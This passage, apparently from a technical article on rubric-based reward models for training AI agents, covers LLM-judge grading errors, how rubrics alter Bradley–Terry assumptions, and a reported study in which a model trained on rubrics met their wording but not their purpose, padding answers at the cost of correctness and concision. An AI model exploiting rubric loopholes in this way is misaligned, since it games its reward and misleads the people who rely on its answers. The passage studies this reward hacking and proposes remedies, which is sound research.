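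- The judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. For an agent, the criterion might be "confirms the price and the cancellation terms", when the agent confirmed only the price.
- The judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, such as assuming that an agent checked the budget because it mentioned the total.
- The judge accepted something related but different, such as a search for refundable hotels instead of a refundable booking.

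Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first kind of error, but each part then earns credit separately unless the developer regroups the parts or makes them mandatory.

Using a stronger judge didn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After a model was trained with the stronger judge on medical questions, the three evaluating models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

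The trained model had met the wording of the rubrics but missed their purpose. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving things out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this link is only a correlation, and the preferences came from language models rather than people. Still, an agent trained on a rubric full of "searches for", "checks" and "confirms" would have an incentive to search, check and confirm far more than the user needs.

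A developer can add criteria once such behaviour appears. *CARE* (2026) does this during training and makes the new criteria vetoes, so a response that exploits a known loophole gets no reward. This only works for loopholes that someone has noticed. A good way to find others is to regularly ask raters which of two runs they prefer, without showing them the rubric.

### What rubrics do to the assumptions of Bradley–Terry

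The answer depends on how the developer builds the reward model.

| Assumption | Written weights, runs scored separately | Weights fitted to choices | Judge reads both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale of quality | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Moved to the scores | Kept | Removed |
| No influence of circumstances | Moved to the criteria and the judge | Kept for the choices | Moved to the judge |
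| Interchangeable raters | Moved to whoever writes the rubric | Kept | Kept if training pools raters |

Only a judge that reads both runs can compare them without scoring each on a single scale. Even then, counting wins to get a reward for training puts the runs back on a single scale.

When people write the weights by hand, no model is fitted to choices from a list, so near-identical steps can't distort the scores by dividing those choices among themselves. Each option's score still doesn't depend on the alternatives, so the scores can't reproduce a decoy's effect on people. Fitting the weights with Plackett–Luce brings back the original assumption and its problem with duplicates. A judge that only compares pairs makes no prediction about longer lists, but if it writes new criteria for every pair, its comparisons may not be consistent with each other.

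Scoring runs separately removes the effect of which run came first, but any other circumstances that affect the judgment have to appear in the criteria. A rubric written from the user's first message would contain the €1,200 limit, so the quick run would pass every check even though a later message changed the budget. The criterion "within the user's latest budget" avoids this, provided the judge finds the later message in the log.

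When one person sets the weights, that person's priorities apply to everyone, including people who disagree with them. But written weights are easy to change. A traveller in a hurry and a traveller short of money can use the same four criteria with different weights, and the agent can ask which weights each traveller prefers before it books anything.
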